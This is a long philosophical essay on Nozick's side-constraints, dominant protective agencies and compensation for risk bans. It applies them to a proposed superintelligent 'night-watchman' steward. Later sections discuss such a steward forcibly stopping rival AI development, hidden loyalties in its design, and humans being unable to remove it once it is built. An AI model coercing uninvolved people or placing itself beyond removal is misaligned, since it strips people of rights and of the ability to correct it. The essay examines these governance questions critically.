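# Nozick's side-constraints and dominant protective agency as a model for a superintelligent protector

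## What are side-constraints, and why are they a problem for a protector of rights?

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, defends the minimal state, or night-watchman state, which is limited to protecting everyone in its territory against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract. Nozick held that people have rights which no person or group, including a government, may violate. He tried to show that a minimal state could arise among people who had no government without violating anyone's rights. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose giving a similarly narrow job to a machine far more capable than any human being. Both ideas face the same difficulty, because protecting people from force requires using force, some of which may fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

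Suppose two families in a valley without a government are killing each other in a feud. A third family, the Marlows, owns many rifles and has never harmed anyone. Each feuding family keeps striking first because it fears the Marlows will join the other side. Some of the people in danger are clients of a protective agency, a firm or association that enforces its clients' rights where there is no state. The agency cannot catch the killers in time, but it knows the killing would stop if the Marlows had no rifles. The Marlows refuse to give them up.

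If the agency takes the rifles, it uses force on peaceful people and seizes their property, which its clients pay it to prevent. If it leaves the Marlows alone, others kill more people. Can a protector whose only task is to stop people from violating one another's rights do that without violating rights itself? Does the answer change when the protector is a superintelligence?

Feuds are central to Nozick's starting point, the state of nature, a condition without government that he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. People there enforce their own rights. As judges in their own cases, they overestimate the harm done to them and punish too harshly, which gives the other side a grievance. Even if one side says it has finished retaliating, the other can feel safe only if it knows that the first no longer feels owed anything. So people there have good reason to want a protector.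 What the protector may do to the Marlows depends on what kind of thing a right is.

### Rights as goals and rights as constraints

Nozick held that rights are side-constraints. A side-constraint is a limit on what an agent may do to others, and it holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches by someone else. He rejected the view that respect for rights is a goal, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". On that view, the agency should minimize the total rights violations in the society, weighted by how grave they are. This keeps the structure of utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the greatest total happiness, but replaces the goal of more happiness with the goal of fewer violations.

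In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime is about to burn and kill its way through part of a town, and an official could calm it by punishing a man the official knows is innocent. Nozick gives no figures, but suppose that the mob will kill five people unless the official hangs this man, and that hanging him would save all five. Let *p* be the number of rights violations the official commits and *q* the number others commit. A utilitarian of rights minimises *p* + *q*. Hanging the man gives 1 + 0 = 1 and refusing gives 0 + 5 = 5, so the official should hang him. For someone who accepts side-constraints, an act is permissible only if *p* = 0, and *q* matters only in choosing among the acts that meet this condition. The hanging doesn't meet it, and still wouldn't if the mob were going to kill fifty people, although the utilitarian's total for refusing would rise to 50.

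Ordinary utilitarians have a familiar reply to such stories. *Nozick on Rights*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes that puts the deaths in the riot at ten, points out that the execution could have many other consequences, which might outweigh the ten lives. That may often be true, but the innocent man's safety would still depend on the consequences, and ordinary utilitarianism would recommend a well-hidden injustice if it produced the best result.

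The same reasoning applies to seizing the Marlows' rifles, except that the violations have unequal weights. If the seizure counts as 1 and each of the five expected killings as 20, the comparison is 1 against 100. Disarming the Marlows therefore looks much more reasonable than hanging an innocent man, and a constraint that forbids it looks much harder to justify.

These constraints permit self-defence, so the agency may fight the killers. Nozick thought you may use force even against an innocent threat, such as a man someone has thrown down a well on top of you, though he admitted he was avoiding the question of which principles govern such cases. The Marlows are not a threat of this kind, because they are dangerous only through what other people fear they might do.

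Nozick considered in a footnote whether a side-constraint could be turned back into a goal by giving an agent's own violations infinite weight, so that no number of violations by others could outweigh one of them. He thought the device "gimmicky", and noted that the goal would then have to contain an expression such as "my doing something". The device also fails to reproduce the constraint. If hanging one innocent man today were the only way for the agent to avoid hanging two next year, minimizing its own violations would require today's hanging, which a side-constraint forbids.

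### Why accept constraints at all?

The obvious objection to side-constraints is that it is irrational to forbid a rights violation that would prevent more violations. Eric Mack's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, argues that this objection rests on two assumptions, both of which Nozick rejects. The first is that an act such as killing is wrong because of its bad results, and the second is that the badness of several such results adds up across the victims. Anyone who accepts both will find it absurd to let a murderer kill three people when killing one other person would save them.

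Nozick's reason is the separateness of persons. Each of us sometimes accepts a cost for a larger benefit, as when we go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Nozick argued that this does not justify making some people bear costs so that others gain more. The person who suffers at the dentist's is the person who later benefits, but a society is not a person: "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." If the official hangs the innocent man, the five gain, but he loses the only life he has and gets nothing in return. Nozick, following Kant, held that people are ends and not merely means, and hanging the man would treat him as a tool.

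John Rawls had made much the same criticism of utilitarianism three years earlier, in *A Theory of Justice*, but he drew a different conclusion. He looked for principles that everyone would accept under fair conditions of agreement, and arrived at a state that does far more than keep the peace. The separateness of persons therefore does not lead directly to Nozick's constraints, and his case depends heavily on the steps in between.

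Mack finds a gap in those steps. Nozick wrote that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others". This can mean that costs and benefits do not balance across different lives, so no one has to give something up merely because others would gain more. It can also mean that anyone who imposes such a loss wrongs the person who bears it. Nozick needs the second, stronger claim, but Mack thinks he did not see that it was a separate one. Mack's *Prerogatives, restrictions, and rights* (2005) explains the difference in terms borrowed from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A prerogative allows me not to sacrifice myself for the best overall outcome, while a restriction forbids you to sacrifice me.

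If the Marlows have only a prerogative, they do nothing wrong by keeping their rifles, but the agency may also do nothing wrong by taking them. The seizure is a violation only if a restriction forbids it. Mack thinks we can get from prerogatives to restrictions, and the 2005 article defends restrictions that forbid people to suppress one another's prerogatives. This has some force, since permission to keep one's rifles is worth little if anybody may take them. But a utilitarian can reject Nozick's starting point. As Mack concedes, the utilitarian need not believe in a social super-person. They need only hold that reducing harm is rational whoever suffers it, and that going to the dentist is the special case in which all the harm falls on one person.

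In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson objects to a different step in Nozick's chapter, which he calls an illicit slide from "some" to "all", or from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can agree that people's separateness protects them against some sacrifices but doubt that it protects them against every sacrifice, however small the loss (a few rifles, say, rather than a life) and however large the gain.

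In the same footnote, Nozick asked whether side-constraints are absolute or whether one may break them to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and said that he hoped largely to avoid the question. If there is such an exception, the official may hang the innocent man once enough deaths are at stake. Nozick did not say how many, or describe what a morality with this exception would look like. An agency in a valley could probably go for years without needing to know. A protector of a whole civilisation would constantly face possible catastrophes, so a side-constraint with no stated threshold for exceptions might constrain it very little.

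### From protective agencies to a state

In Nozick's account of how a state could arise, people first answer one another's calls for help and later pay firms to do it. The firms fight or agree on common judges until one agency, or a federation of agencies, becomes dominant, meaning that no rival in its territory can successfully oppose it. A few independents remain, who are not its clients and enforce their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to use against its clients any enforcement methods it considers unreliable. It thereby becomes an ultraminimal state, which monopolises force in a territory but protects only those who pay. It owes the independents compensation for the disadvantage, and it becomes a minimal state when it compensates them with protection. Nozick claimed that the monopoly would arise without violating anyone's rights, and that its operators would then have a moral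 duty to extend their protection.

The ultraminimal state led Nozick to discuss side-constraints. Its defenders appear to contradict themselves, because they say that a state's only legitimate business is protecting rights, yet they leave people who cannot pay unprotected. Nozick replied that this is a contradiction only for a utilitarian of rights. If rights are constraints, failing to protect a poor man does not violate his rights, while forcing his neighbour to pay for the protection may violate the neighbour's. Nozick added that the position is consistent only if the monopoly on force does not itself violate rights, and he did not think that consistency made it acceptable.

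Individualist anarchists accept much the same rights as Nozick and conclude that no state can respect them. Nozick took their view seriously. He called whether there should be any state at all the fundamental question of political philosophy, and he credited a long conversation with the economist Murray Rothbard for his interest in individualist anarchism. The anarchists argue that when someone who is not a client of the agency catches a thief, establishes the thief's guilt and exacts a fair penalty, he does just what the agency does for its clients. If the agency violates no rights by doing this, neither does he. If the agency then punishes him for it, it uses force against someone who has violated no one's rights, which breaks a side-constraint.

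In 1969, Roy Childs posed a version of this problem as a dilemma in an open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who favoured a minimal state. Suppose a citizen sets up a service that competes with the state's courts and police. If the state closes the service by force, the state has started the violence, but if it lets the service trade, it has given up its monopoly and is one more firm. Nozick tried to answer this argument, but Jared Warren, who recounts it in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), thinks he failed.

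The anarchists' second charge is that a state is funded by taxes and that taxation is theft. Scholars disagree about whether this applies to Nozick's state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, his minimal state may tax citizens to pay for police, courts and an army. Mack denies this and describes Nozick's state as a business funded by selling protection to its customers. Nozick's own wording gives some support to each side, since he compares the minimal state to a voucher scheme paid for out of taxes and later argues that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour. On Mack's reading, the anarchists' case rests entirely on the monopoly, and so on what the protector does to people who have attacked nobody.

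### The superintelligent protector

A superintelligence is an AI system that could outperform all humans at every cognitive task, as described in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). In this report, a steward is a superintelligent AI system with lasting responsibility for protecting a civilisation. Some writers want to limit a steward to the job of a night-watchman, which is only to keep the peace. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with this limited role could get humanity through a dangerous period, that rival powers such as the United States and China could all agree to it, and that it would leave the large decisions about the future to people who will be wiser and safer than we are.

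Nozick wondered whether beings far above us would have to respect our rights. He imagined visitors from another planet who pass through fourteen stages of moral development beyond ours, and who report that they can see it is permissible to sacrifice human beings for their sake. Side-constraints might forbid sacrificing people for anyone, or they might forbid it only for the sake of other people and allow it for the sake of something higher. Nozick observed that the two theories agree about every case that people have actually faced, so our settled moral judgements give us little help in choosing between them. Someone who wants a steward to observe side-constraints therefore cannot assume that it would find them by studying human morality.

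Even a steward that observed side-constraints would soon face cases like Marlow's. Neyman's night watchman has to stop people from building rival superintelligences that might overpower it, and those people may not have harmed anyone.

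## How does one protection agency come to dominate, and does its origin matter?

In the second chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that one agency could become dominant without anyone having planned it, and he sets out the steps.

### From neighbours to a dominant agency

People in a place like the Marlows' valley might first form a mutual-protection association, whose members all answer any member's call for help. They are stronger together, but everyone is always on call, and a quarrelsome or paranoid member can summon the rest by claiming to be a victim. A dispute between two members is worse, since both call on the same people. If the association stays out of such disputes, it will probably break up into hostile groups, and aggressors will join as many associations as they can to be safe from all of them. Nozick therefore expected the associations that survive to adopt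 some procedure for finding out who is in the right.

Division of labour relieves people of the burden of being on call. Some people take up protection as paid work, and firms sell policies at different prices. These firms tend to take over detection, arrest, trial and punishment. An agency can refuse to defend clients against counter-retaliation if they retaliated without its permission, so it need not make them promise to give up private revenge.

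Sooner or later clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. One then tries to punish a person whom the other is trying to protect. Nozick thought only three outcomes worth considering:

1. The agencies fight and one of them always wins. The loser's clients, who are now badly protected, move to the winner.
2. Each agency wins near its own centre of power. People who live under one agency but subscribe to the other either move house or change agency.
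3. The agencies are evenly matched. To avoid frequent and costly battles, they agree to accept the rulings of a common judge, or agree on rules about which of them has jurisdiction.

In every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system for judging disputes and enforcing rights.

Rothbard, in a chapter that Mises Daily reprinted as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, thought the battles were absurd. War is expensive and drives customers away, so sensible agencies would arrange for arbitration in advance. This is a fair point about business, but it only makes the third outcome more likely. Rothbard also argued that the battles contradict Nozick's assumption that the agencies act in good faith, because at least one side in any fight must be the aggressor. This seems wrong, since honest agencies can disagree about what rights people have. Nozick's example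 is copyright, which some libertarians accept and others reject. One agency might forcibly stop a man from publishing a book while another defended his right to publish it, each sincerely believing that it was protecting a client.

### Why protection tends towards monopoly

Nozick argues that the market for protection, unlike most markets, would not support many sellers, because the worth of protection is relative. My car still gets me to work if my neighbour buys a faster one, but my bodyguard is of little use against a neighbour whose bodyguard always beats mine. As more people buy the strongest agency's protection, a weaker agency's clients are more likely to find themselves in a dispute with someone better protected. Some of them leave, so the weaker agency loses income and strength, which leads more clients to leave.

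Mack gives a more peaceful explanation in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. People who belong to the same agency or network can settle their disputes cheaply, so each new client makes the network more attractive to the next. This process needs no battles, so Rothbard's complaint about them doesn't apply. However, it explains why people would want common rules better than why they would want a common firm, since separate firms can share rules, as telephone companies do when their customers call one another.

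Rothbard also cited historical cases against the claim that one agency would come to dominate. At the fairs of Champagne, he wrote, courts run by merchants, nobles and the Church competed for hundreds of years without any becoming dominant, and Ireland had competing jurists and protection agencies for a thousand years before the Cromwellian conquest. He added that the United States had over 23,000 professional arbitrators. The arbitrators are weak evidence, because they work in a country where the state can enforce a judgment against someone who rejects it. The older cases are stronger evidence against Nozick, although Rothbard only sketched them.

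Nozick considered whether people who dislike states could foresee all this and refuse to join. He set out the choices facing you and one other person as a table of payoffs, with yours first in each pair. "Join" in the table means joining an association and also trying to stop the other person from joining one.

| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **You join** | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
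| **You stay out** | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* |

As long as *x* is less than 10, you do better by joining, whether or not the other person does. You get 5 instead of 0 if they join, and 10 instead of *x* if they stay out. The same is true for them, so you both join and get 5. If *x* is 7, you would both have been better off if neither had joined. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Nozick observed that the state, often presented as the cure for such dilemmas, would here be the "unfortunate outcome" of one.

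The table leaves out moral constraints, and Nozick denied that anyone may forcibly stop others from joining an agency or strengthening a rival one. People who respect this limit still do better by joining than by staying out. But an agency may then become dominant only by attracting clients, not by crippling its competitors.

### What an invisible-hand explanation is for

Nozick called this kind of account an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith. It explains what looks like deliberate design as a by-product of people's pursuit of other aims. Money is one of his examples. People who barter accept goods that they can easily pass on, so they converge on durable, portable goods without ever agreeing to invent money. Another is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people want only a modest majority of their neighbours (say 55 per cent) to belong to their own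 group. They move house until they have this, and the result can be extreme segregation that nobody wanted. In the same way, a family that buys protection from a feud need not intend to found a state.

Explanations of this kind appealed to Nozick partly because they do not assume what they are supposed to explain, whereas saying that a state arose because people wanted one uses the idea of a state to account for it. They also let him do without Locke's social compact, an agreement among people to set up a government. Nozick saw little point in stretching "compact" to cover every result of separate voluntary choices, since it would then also cover who is sitting in which cinema on a given evening.

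Nozick claimed only partial success for his invisible-hand explanation. It explains how one agency becomes the only effective enforcer in a territory, but not the right to enforce rights, which everyone in the state of nature already has. Childs objected that an invisible hand does not produce even the monopoly, because at some point the agency makes a conscious and highly visible decision to suppress its competitors. Nozick could answer that the people who decide this are trying to protect their clients from particular dangers and need not be trying to create a state. That answer preserves the invisible-hand explanation but does not show that suppressing competitors is permissible.

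It is also not enough for every step to be permissible. Mises Wire's *Nozick and the Minimal State* imagines someone who uses high-pressure tactics that fall just short of violating rights to get everyone on the block to hand over their property. The result hardly seems justified, because some of those people have probably acted against their own interests. The article therefore reads Nozick as claiming that each step towards the state is also reasonable. If so, the case in which *x* is 7 is a serious problem for him, since each person acts reasonably and both end up worse off.

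### Too many agencies, or too few independents

Evenly matched agencies that agree on a common judge remain separate firms, but Nozick described the result as "one unified federal judicial system" and treated it as a single dominant agency. Mack's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the members may go on competing over prices and the kinds of protection they offer, perhaps so much that the federation is not a state. Childs argued that we might as well say all the farmers in the world have a monopoly on food, a comparison Warren repeats. Rothbard added that a dispute has two parties and needs only one arbitrator, so the agencies could use thousands of arbitrators with no supreme court above them.

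Mack's anniversary essay gives the best reply. On his reading of Nozick, the dominant agency might require other agencies to submit their procedures for inspection and give up any it judges too risky. Whether it has the right to do this is a separate question. An agency forced to comply keeps its name and customers but becomes a dependent affiliate.

This reply works only if somebody can do the inspecting. If a common court can enforce its rulings against any member that defies it, the federation is much like a state, however much its members compete. If the agencies merely have agreements that each can drop when they no longer suit it, nobody has the final say, and Childs's farmers are a good comparison. Nozick's third outcome could be either arrangement, and he gave no reason to think that agencies would choose a court with the power to enforce its rulings.

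A second objection, raised in Mises Wire, is that the "cascading" rush of clients to the winning agency might not stop until everyone has joined. Nozick needs some independents, since the dominant agency becomes a minimal state by extending its protection to them. If everyone joins, the agency is just a very successful firm, to which an anarchist has no objection. But without such a rush, no agency becomes dominant.

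Nozick accepted that almost everyone would join, but he thought some people would refuse: those whose religion forbids them to buy protection, misanthropes who will not hire or cooperate with anyone, and pacifists who will not support any institution that uses force. The pacifists do not help his argument, because they would not use force to enforce their own rights, so the agency would have nothing to forbid. The misanthropes might help it, and so might the Marlows, who have enough rifles to feel safe without an agency.

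*Mises Wire* insists that a substantial number of people must remain outside the agency, but a few seem to be enough, since one family can make the anarchist's complaint against the monopoly as well as a thousand can. Even if everybody had joined, the agency would already be prepared to act as a state if it would use force to stop a client who left and began to punish wrongdoers without its approval.

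### Can a good story justify a state with a bad history?

Even if Nozick's story is coherent, no state is known to have arisen this way. Rothbard held that every state whose origins we can trace began in violence and conquest, so the story could justify only a state that grows out of some future anarchy. On this view, Nozick should have joined the anarchists in calling for the abolition of all existing states, then waited for a new one to emerge through the invisible-hand process he described.

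Whether this is fair depends on what Nozick meant the story to prove, and Warren distinguishes two possibilities. Nozick may have meant only that a minimal state *could* arise without violating rights, even if some people never consented to it. That would refute anarchists who say that no such state can be just, but we could infer nothing from it about the states we have. Or he may have meant that a minimal state *would* have arisen if nobody had violated anyone's rights, in which case we might learn from the story what institutions we ought to have now. Warren thinks a dominant agency could plausibly arise but doubts that one would, because stalemates and stable markets seem more likely.

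Mack's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, citing Jeffrey Paul (1979), describes a hard case for anyone who judges a state by its history. Some aggressive people seize a powerful coercive apparatus built up through many years of murder and plunder, then immediately become conscientious libertarians. As quickly as they can, they turn the apparatus to suppressing rights violations, using only permissible means. This state has terrible origins, yet Mack thinks our judgement of it should depend mainly on how it behaves now. If its police stop a burglar, for example, it would be odd to object that their predecessors were murderers.

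Ralf Bader's 2017 argument, which both Mack and Warren describe, makes history matter without condemning the reformed plunderers' state. A car thief should return your car because you would still have it if he had not stolen it. Bader applies the same test to political institutions. Where rights violations have shaped them, justice requires the institutions that would have existed without those violations. If Nozick is right that these would have been minimal states, larger states must shrink until they are minimal. The reformed plunderers already run a minimal state, so they do not have to dismantle it, although they may owe their victims a great deal.

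Bader's answer depends on the more ambitious version of Nozick's story. If Rothbard is right about how a market in protection would develop, then without the plunder several agencies would have competed, and the plunderers ought to give up their monopoly. The answer also leaves open who should be in charge. Nozick compared the dominant agency to a restaurant, which is entitled to serve and bill the customers who choose it but had no right to be chosen. The plunderers hold power because of other people's crimes and their own, and nothing in Nozick's story entitles them to keep it.

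Nozick tentatively discussed unjust origins near the end of the second part of the book. He would keep a structure that arose unjustly if it contained only rights that individuals already had, provided that people corrected the particular injustices in holdings and positions. He was stricter about a structure whose imagined just history depends on everyone's consent to it. If some actual person would not consent, we must regard the structure as unjust, unless another just history could have led to it.

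Nozick needed this distinction because he had just told a second story, in which people sell shares in themselves until everyone owns a part of everyone else. This produces a modern democratic state, which he did not want to justify, without any blatant violation of rights. His position seems sensible as far as it goes. A state's conduct can give us good reason to keep its structure, while its history still affects who may run it and what they owe. But people are not bound by an agreement merely because they could have made it.

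### Two possible origins for a steward

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests that the night watchman could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, which would avert an all-out race to superintelligence. More generally, a leading actor or a coalition of them could build it. In either case it would not arise through an invisible-hand process, because its builders would intend the whole arrangement from the start. Such a steward could still be legitimate, since a deliberate agreement among everyone affected would be a better foundation than any unplanned process. Nozick used the invisible hand to show that a protector could be justified without such an agreement. People who deliberately build a steward cannot use that argument, so they need either the agreement or some other justification.

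A treaty resembles the outcome in which evenly matched agencies accept a common judge to avoid fighting. Under Neyman's plan, the major powers would first agree on a written statement of the steward's duties. They would then need enough access to the steward's development to be confident that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. Neyman expects hard bargaining and accepts that the powers might have to make an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

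Most citizens never hired their government the way clients hire an agency in Nozick's story. Nozick held that people may not do through a state what they may not do to one another. A government could therefore give a steward only those powers over people that the people had given the government. The people of Taiwan, for example, have not authorised Washington and Beijing to bargain away their protection. Someone who thinks that elected governments speak for their citizens will find a treaty less objectionable, but not every major power has an elected government, and small countries might be left out of the negotiations.

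Neyman compares the task to drafting the United States Constitution, when the states disagreed about the slave trade but still compromised because union was so clearly in their common interest. The comparison is less reassuring than intended, because the enslaved people had no say in the compromise. Neyman recognises this problem in another case, a hypothetical treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Neyman thinks we should regard this treaty as illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for current and future people and did not understand how much they were giving up.

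Both reasons seem to count against a treaty that creates a steward. Neyman could reply that the steward would decide very little, and that later generations could change its duties or retire it. This does differ from giving away a galaxy. But Neyman would require all the major powers to agree to any such change, so any one of them could block it.

If one leading actor launched the steward alone, the result would be more like Nozick's case in which one agency wins every battle. But that agency grows because its rivals' clients choose to join it, whereas a steward could be dominant from its first day without anyone outside the project having chosen it. Nozick would not object to the power alone. He thought that others may not prohibit an act that is harmless unless the agent later decides to do wrong, even if waiting leaves them too weak to resist. But he did not extend this protection to an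 act planned as a first step toward wrongdoing. If it is wrong to stop other people from building a superintelligence, building a steward for that purpose may be such an act.

Like the reformed plunderers, the builders could say that people should judge the steward by its conduct. This is partly right, because a steward that protected everyone and never exceeded its task would be better than many governments with more respectable histories. Bader's test does not settle the matter, since nobody knows whether a history without rights violations would have produced a steward at all. But people can judge conduct only after seeing some of it, and by then they may be unable to remove a steward more powerful than all of them together. While they can still prevent the launch, they can judge the steward only by who is building it, how, and with whose agreement. A treaty has an advantage here, because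 powers that distrust one another would examine the system before anyone switched it on, though the people those powers had agreed to leave unprotected would have no part in the examination.

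## By what right may it stop others from enforcing their own rights, and what must it pay them?

A dominant protector will meet people who never hired it, however it came to dominate. Suppose the Marlows believe that one of the valley agency's clients has stolen their horse. They have no agency of their own, so they hold a family vote, find him guilty, and set out to punish him. The agency considers a family vote an unreliable way to determine guilt. But if it stops the Marlows, it may be using force against people who have identified the thief correctly, and in a state of nature everyone has the right to punish a thief.

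At the end of *Moral Constraints and the State*, the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick set out what he had to prove to answer the anarchists. He had to show that the dominant agency could become an ultraminimal state without violating anyone's rights, and that its operators must then turn it into a minimal state. The argument takes up the next two chapters and runs roughly as follows:

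1. A person's rights draw a moral boundary around them. Others may sometimes cross it without consent if they pay compensation.
2. They may not do so if people fear the crossing, if no payment could make up for it, or if the parties could easily have negotiated beforehand.
3. Some actions might cross a boundary but may turn out to be harmless. People may forbid such an action if it is dangerous enough, provided that they compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages.
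4. Punishing people by an unreliable method is dangerous in this way. It is also wrong to punish someone without properly establishing their guilt.
5. Everyone may therefore stop others from punishing them by unreliable methods, and may authorise an agency to do this for them.
6. Only the dominant agency is strong enough to do it against everybody. The agency therefore has a monopoly in practice, although it claims no special right, and this makes it an ultraminimal state.
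7. Its ban leaves some independents unable to protect themselves against its clients. It must compensate them, and the cheapest way is to protect them. Once it does, it is a minimal state.

### Why not forbid every crossing without consent?

Side-constraints seem to imply that nobody may ever cross another person's boundary without consent. Nozick thought that enforcing this rule strictly would make life very insecure, because even careful people would face punishment for accidents. Consent can also be impossible or very expensive to get. We may not know in advance whom an action will affect, or the person affected may be in a monastery under a six-month vow of silence. Some actions for which consent is this hard to get do so much good that the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off.

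The law can protect a right with a property rule, which lets others cross it only with the holder's consent, or with a liability rule, which lets them cross it if they pay compensation. A property rule normally protects your house, since I can't have it unless you agree to sell. But if a branch from my tree breaks your window, I may owe you only the price of a new one. Nozick used "full compensation" to mean enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened, assuming the victim took reasonable steps to limit the damage.

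One problem with putting every right under a liability rule is that some offenders would escape without paying. Let *p* be the chance of catching an offender, *G* the offender's gain, and *K* the total loss to an offender who is caught, including compensation, the ordeal of a trial and the expense of the investigation. The offence is worth committing, on average, when *p* × *K* is less than (1 − *p*) × *G*. If *p* is a quarter, *K* is 200 and *G* is 100, the expected loss is 50 and the expected gain is 75, so a rule that only required compensation would not deter this offender.

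Even if nobody escaped, a liability rule could not cover every injury. No payment can make a murdered man as well off as he was before. Other injuries can be compensated, but people still fear them. If you heard that someone had broken an arm in a fall and received $2,000, you might think them lucky. But if a stranger told you that he might break your arm some time this month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. In a society that allowed this, many people who were never attacked would live in fear, and nobody would compensate them. Keeping the attacks secret would not help, because people who knew attacks were being hidden could not judge how much danger they were in.

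Fear does not explain every prohibition. Nozick thought that few people would be frightened to hear that someone might borrow their car and fully compensate them. He also objected to how a liability rule divides the benefits of an exchange. Suppose I would pay up to 100 to use your field for a day, and you would accept 30. If we had to bargain, we would settle somewhere in between. If I may simply take the field and pay full compensation, I pay 30 and keep the whole benefit of 70. Nozick found this arbitrary and unfair, and thought negotiation between the two sides was the best way to discover the right price.

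Mack's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that rights in these chapters begin as claims under liability rules, but in effect become claims under property rules wherever proper compensation is impossible or very hard to determine. This happens so often that most rights end up working as property rules. However, Nozick never said exactly how large the benefits of a crossing must be, or how costly the negotiations, before someone may go ahead without consent.

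Mack also thinks that liability rules fit badly with the rest of the book. When Nozick later discusses distributive justice, he describes a property right as the right to decide what happens to a thing, and he condemns seizing the products of people's labour without suggesting that compensation would make it acceptable. Liability rules would also allow the agency to tax people without their consent if the protection it gave them was worth at least as much as the money it took, but on Mack's reading, Nozick's minimal state does not tax anyone.

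Nozick probably depends less on liability rules than this suggests. In the same chapter, he wrote that a system that allowed boundary crossings for compensation would use people as means. He also denied that forbidding a risky action is an ordinary crossing with a price. His argument against the anarchists could therefore still hold if property rules protected everyone against theft and assault. But he would need to explain why people may forbid actions that have not harmed anyone, and why they may have to pay compensation for doing so.

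### Risk and the epileptic driver

Risk is a serious problem for anyone who believes in natural rights. In this tradition, stealing even a penny violates a right. Suppose an action violates your rights if its expected harm to you (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is at least as great as the loss of a penny. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10,000 injury would then violate your rights, which would rule out much ordinary driving. A higher threshold would permit stealing the penny. Nozick could not find a principled threshold and did not think anyone else had.

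People could forbid a risky action, require compensation for anyone it harms, or require compensation for everyone it puts at risk. Paying everyone at risk may be the fairest, but working out who owes what to whom would be enormously expensive. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, since everyone would gain the same freedom to act. Nozick replied that a child killed by one of these risky actions never gets to enjoy that freedom.

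Nozick's main example is a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. The man might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but other people can't know this in advance, and Nozick asked why the man should bear the full burden of their uncertainty. In a society that depends on cars, a ban seriously disadvantages him. The people it makes safer should therefore compensate him for that disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis.

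Nozick holds that people who forbid an epileptic to drive must compensate him, but that they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they forbid to use a dangerous process. He first tried to explain the difference by saying that driving is something almost everyone does. But we can describe almost any action as a normal one. Russian roulette is a way of having fun, and the dangerous process is a way of earning a living. He then asked instead whether the ban leaves someone at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses the most profitable option but has other good ones is not disadvantaged in this sense. If the dangerous process were the manufacturer's only way to earn a living, Nozick thought compensation might be due.

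Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid actions that only might harm others must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages, but only for that disadvantage. The principle also discourages unreasonable bans. If keeping epileptics off the roads benefits everyone else less than it disadvantages the epileptics, the others will not be willing to pay enough compensation, and they should not impose the ban. A steward that stopped people from building rival AI systems would face the same question of compensation, since many of those people might never have harmed anyone.

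An obvious objection is that if you have a right to forbid the action, you owe nothing, and if you have no such right, you should stop forbidding it. Nozick replied that this dilemma is "too short", because you might have a right to forbid the action only if you pay. Such a conditional right is coherent. A lease, for example, can allow a tenant to leave early if she pays an extra month's rent. But the epileptic, unlike the landlord, has not agreed to any terms, so why shouldn't the other drivers have to buy his agreement?

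Nozick's answer depends on productive exchange. When I buy bread from you, I end up better off than if you had never existed. When I pay a blackmailer to keep quiet, I end up only as well off as if he had never existed, and I would lose nothing if such deals were impossible. Nozick would let a blackmailer charge only for what he gives up by keeping silent, not counting the hush money itself. For example, an author who finds your secret while researching a book may charge you the royalties the book will lose by leaving it out, but no more, even if you would pay more.

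The epileptic has his own reasons for wanting to drive, so he is not a blackmailer. Still, when he stays off the road, other people gain only a smaller chance that he will injure them. Nozick concluded that they owe him compensation for his disadvantage, not whatever price he could have negotiated. This seems reasonable if other people are already entitled to be free of the risk. If they are not, the epileptic is more like the neighbour in another of Nozick's examples, who wants to put up an ugly building on his own land. Nozick thought that this neighbour may bargain for as much as he can get. The idea of productive exchange therefore helps to determine how much compensation a ban requires, but it does not show that anyone may impose the ban.

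Warren quotes a 1977 reply to Nozick by the anarchist Randy Barnett, who objected that payment makes an exchange permissible only when both sides agree to it. In Barnett's view, an aggressor owes compensation afterwards, but paying it does not make the aggression acceptable. He added that without an agreement there is no right price. Warren points out that Nozick never thought payment could excuse just any violation, because he applied the principle of compensation only to bans on risky actions. The complaint about prices is also less serious than it looks. We know roughly what taxis would cost someone banned from driving, but not when that expense becomes a "disadvantage", and Nozick admitted that he had no theory of this.

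Rothbard was more alarmed, writing that once fear of other people's risky activities can justify force, "the sky is the limit" and any tyranny becomes possible. Nozick partly answers this in a footnote, which says that an act must cross the boundary of someone's rights before forbidding it can even be considered. A book or a religion therefore can't be forbidden just because it frightens people. But Warren notes that Nozick also lets the agency forbid methods of punishment that it knows too little about to judge, which gives the agency a great deal of freedom.

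Warren would allow force only against aggressive acts, such as an armed robber trying to enter a house, and not against acts that merely make a violation more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. This distinction is attractive, but Warren concedes that it does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. Anyone who wants to stop drunk drivers before they hit someone, including an anarchist, needs a rule about risk.

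### Which independents may the agency stop?

Mack reads Nozick as distinguishing three kinds of independent, according to how dangerous their methods of enforcement are.

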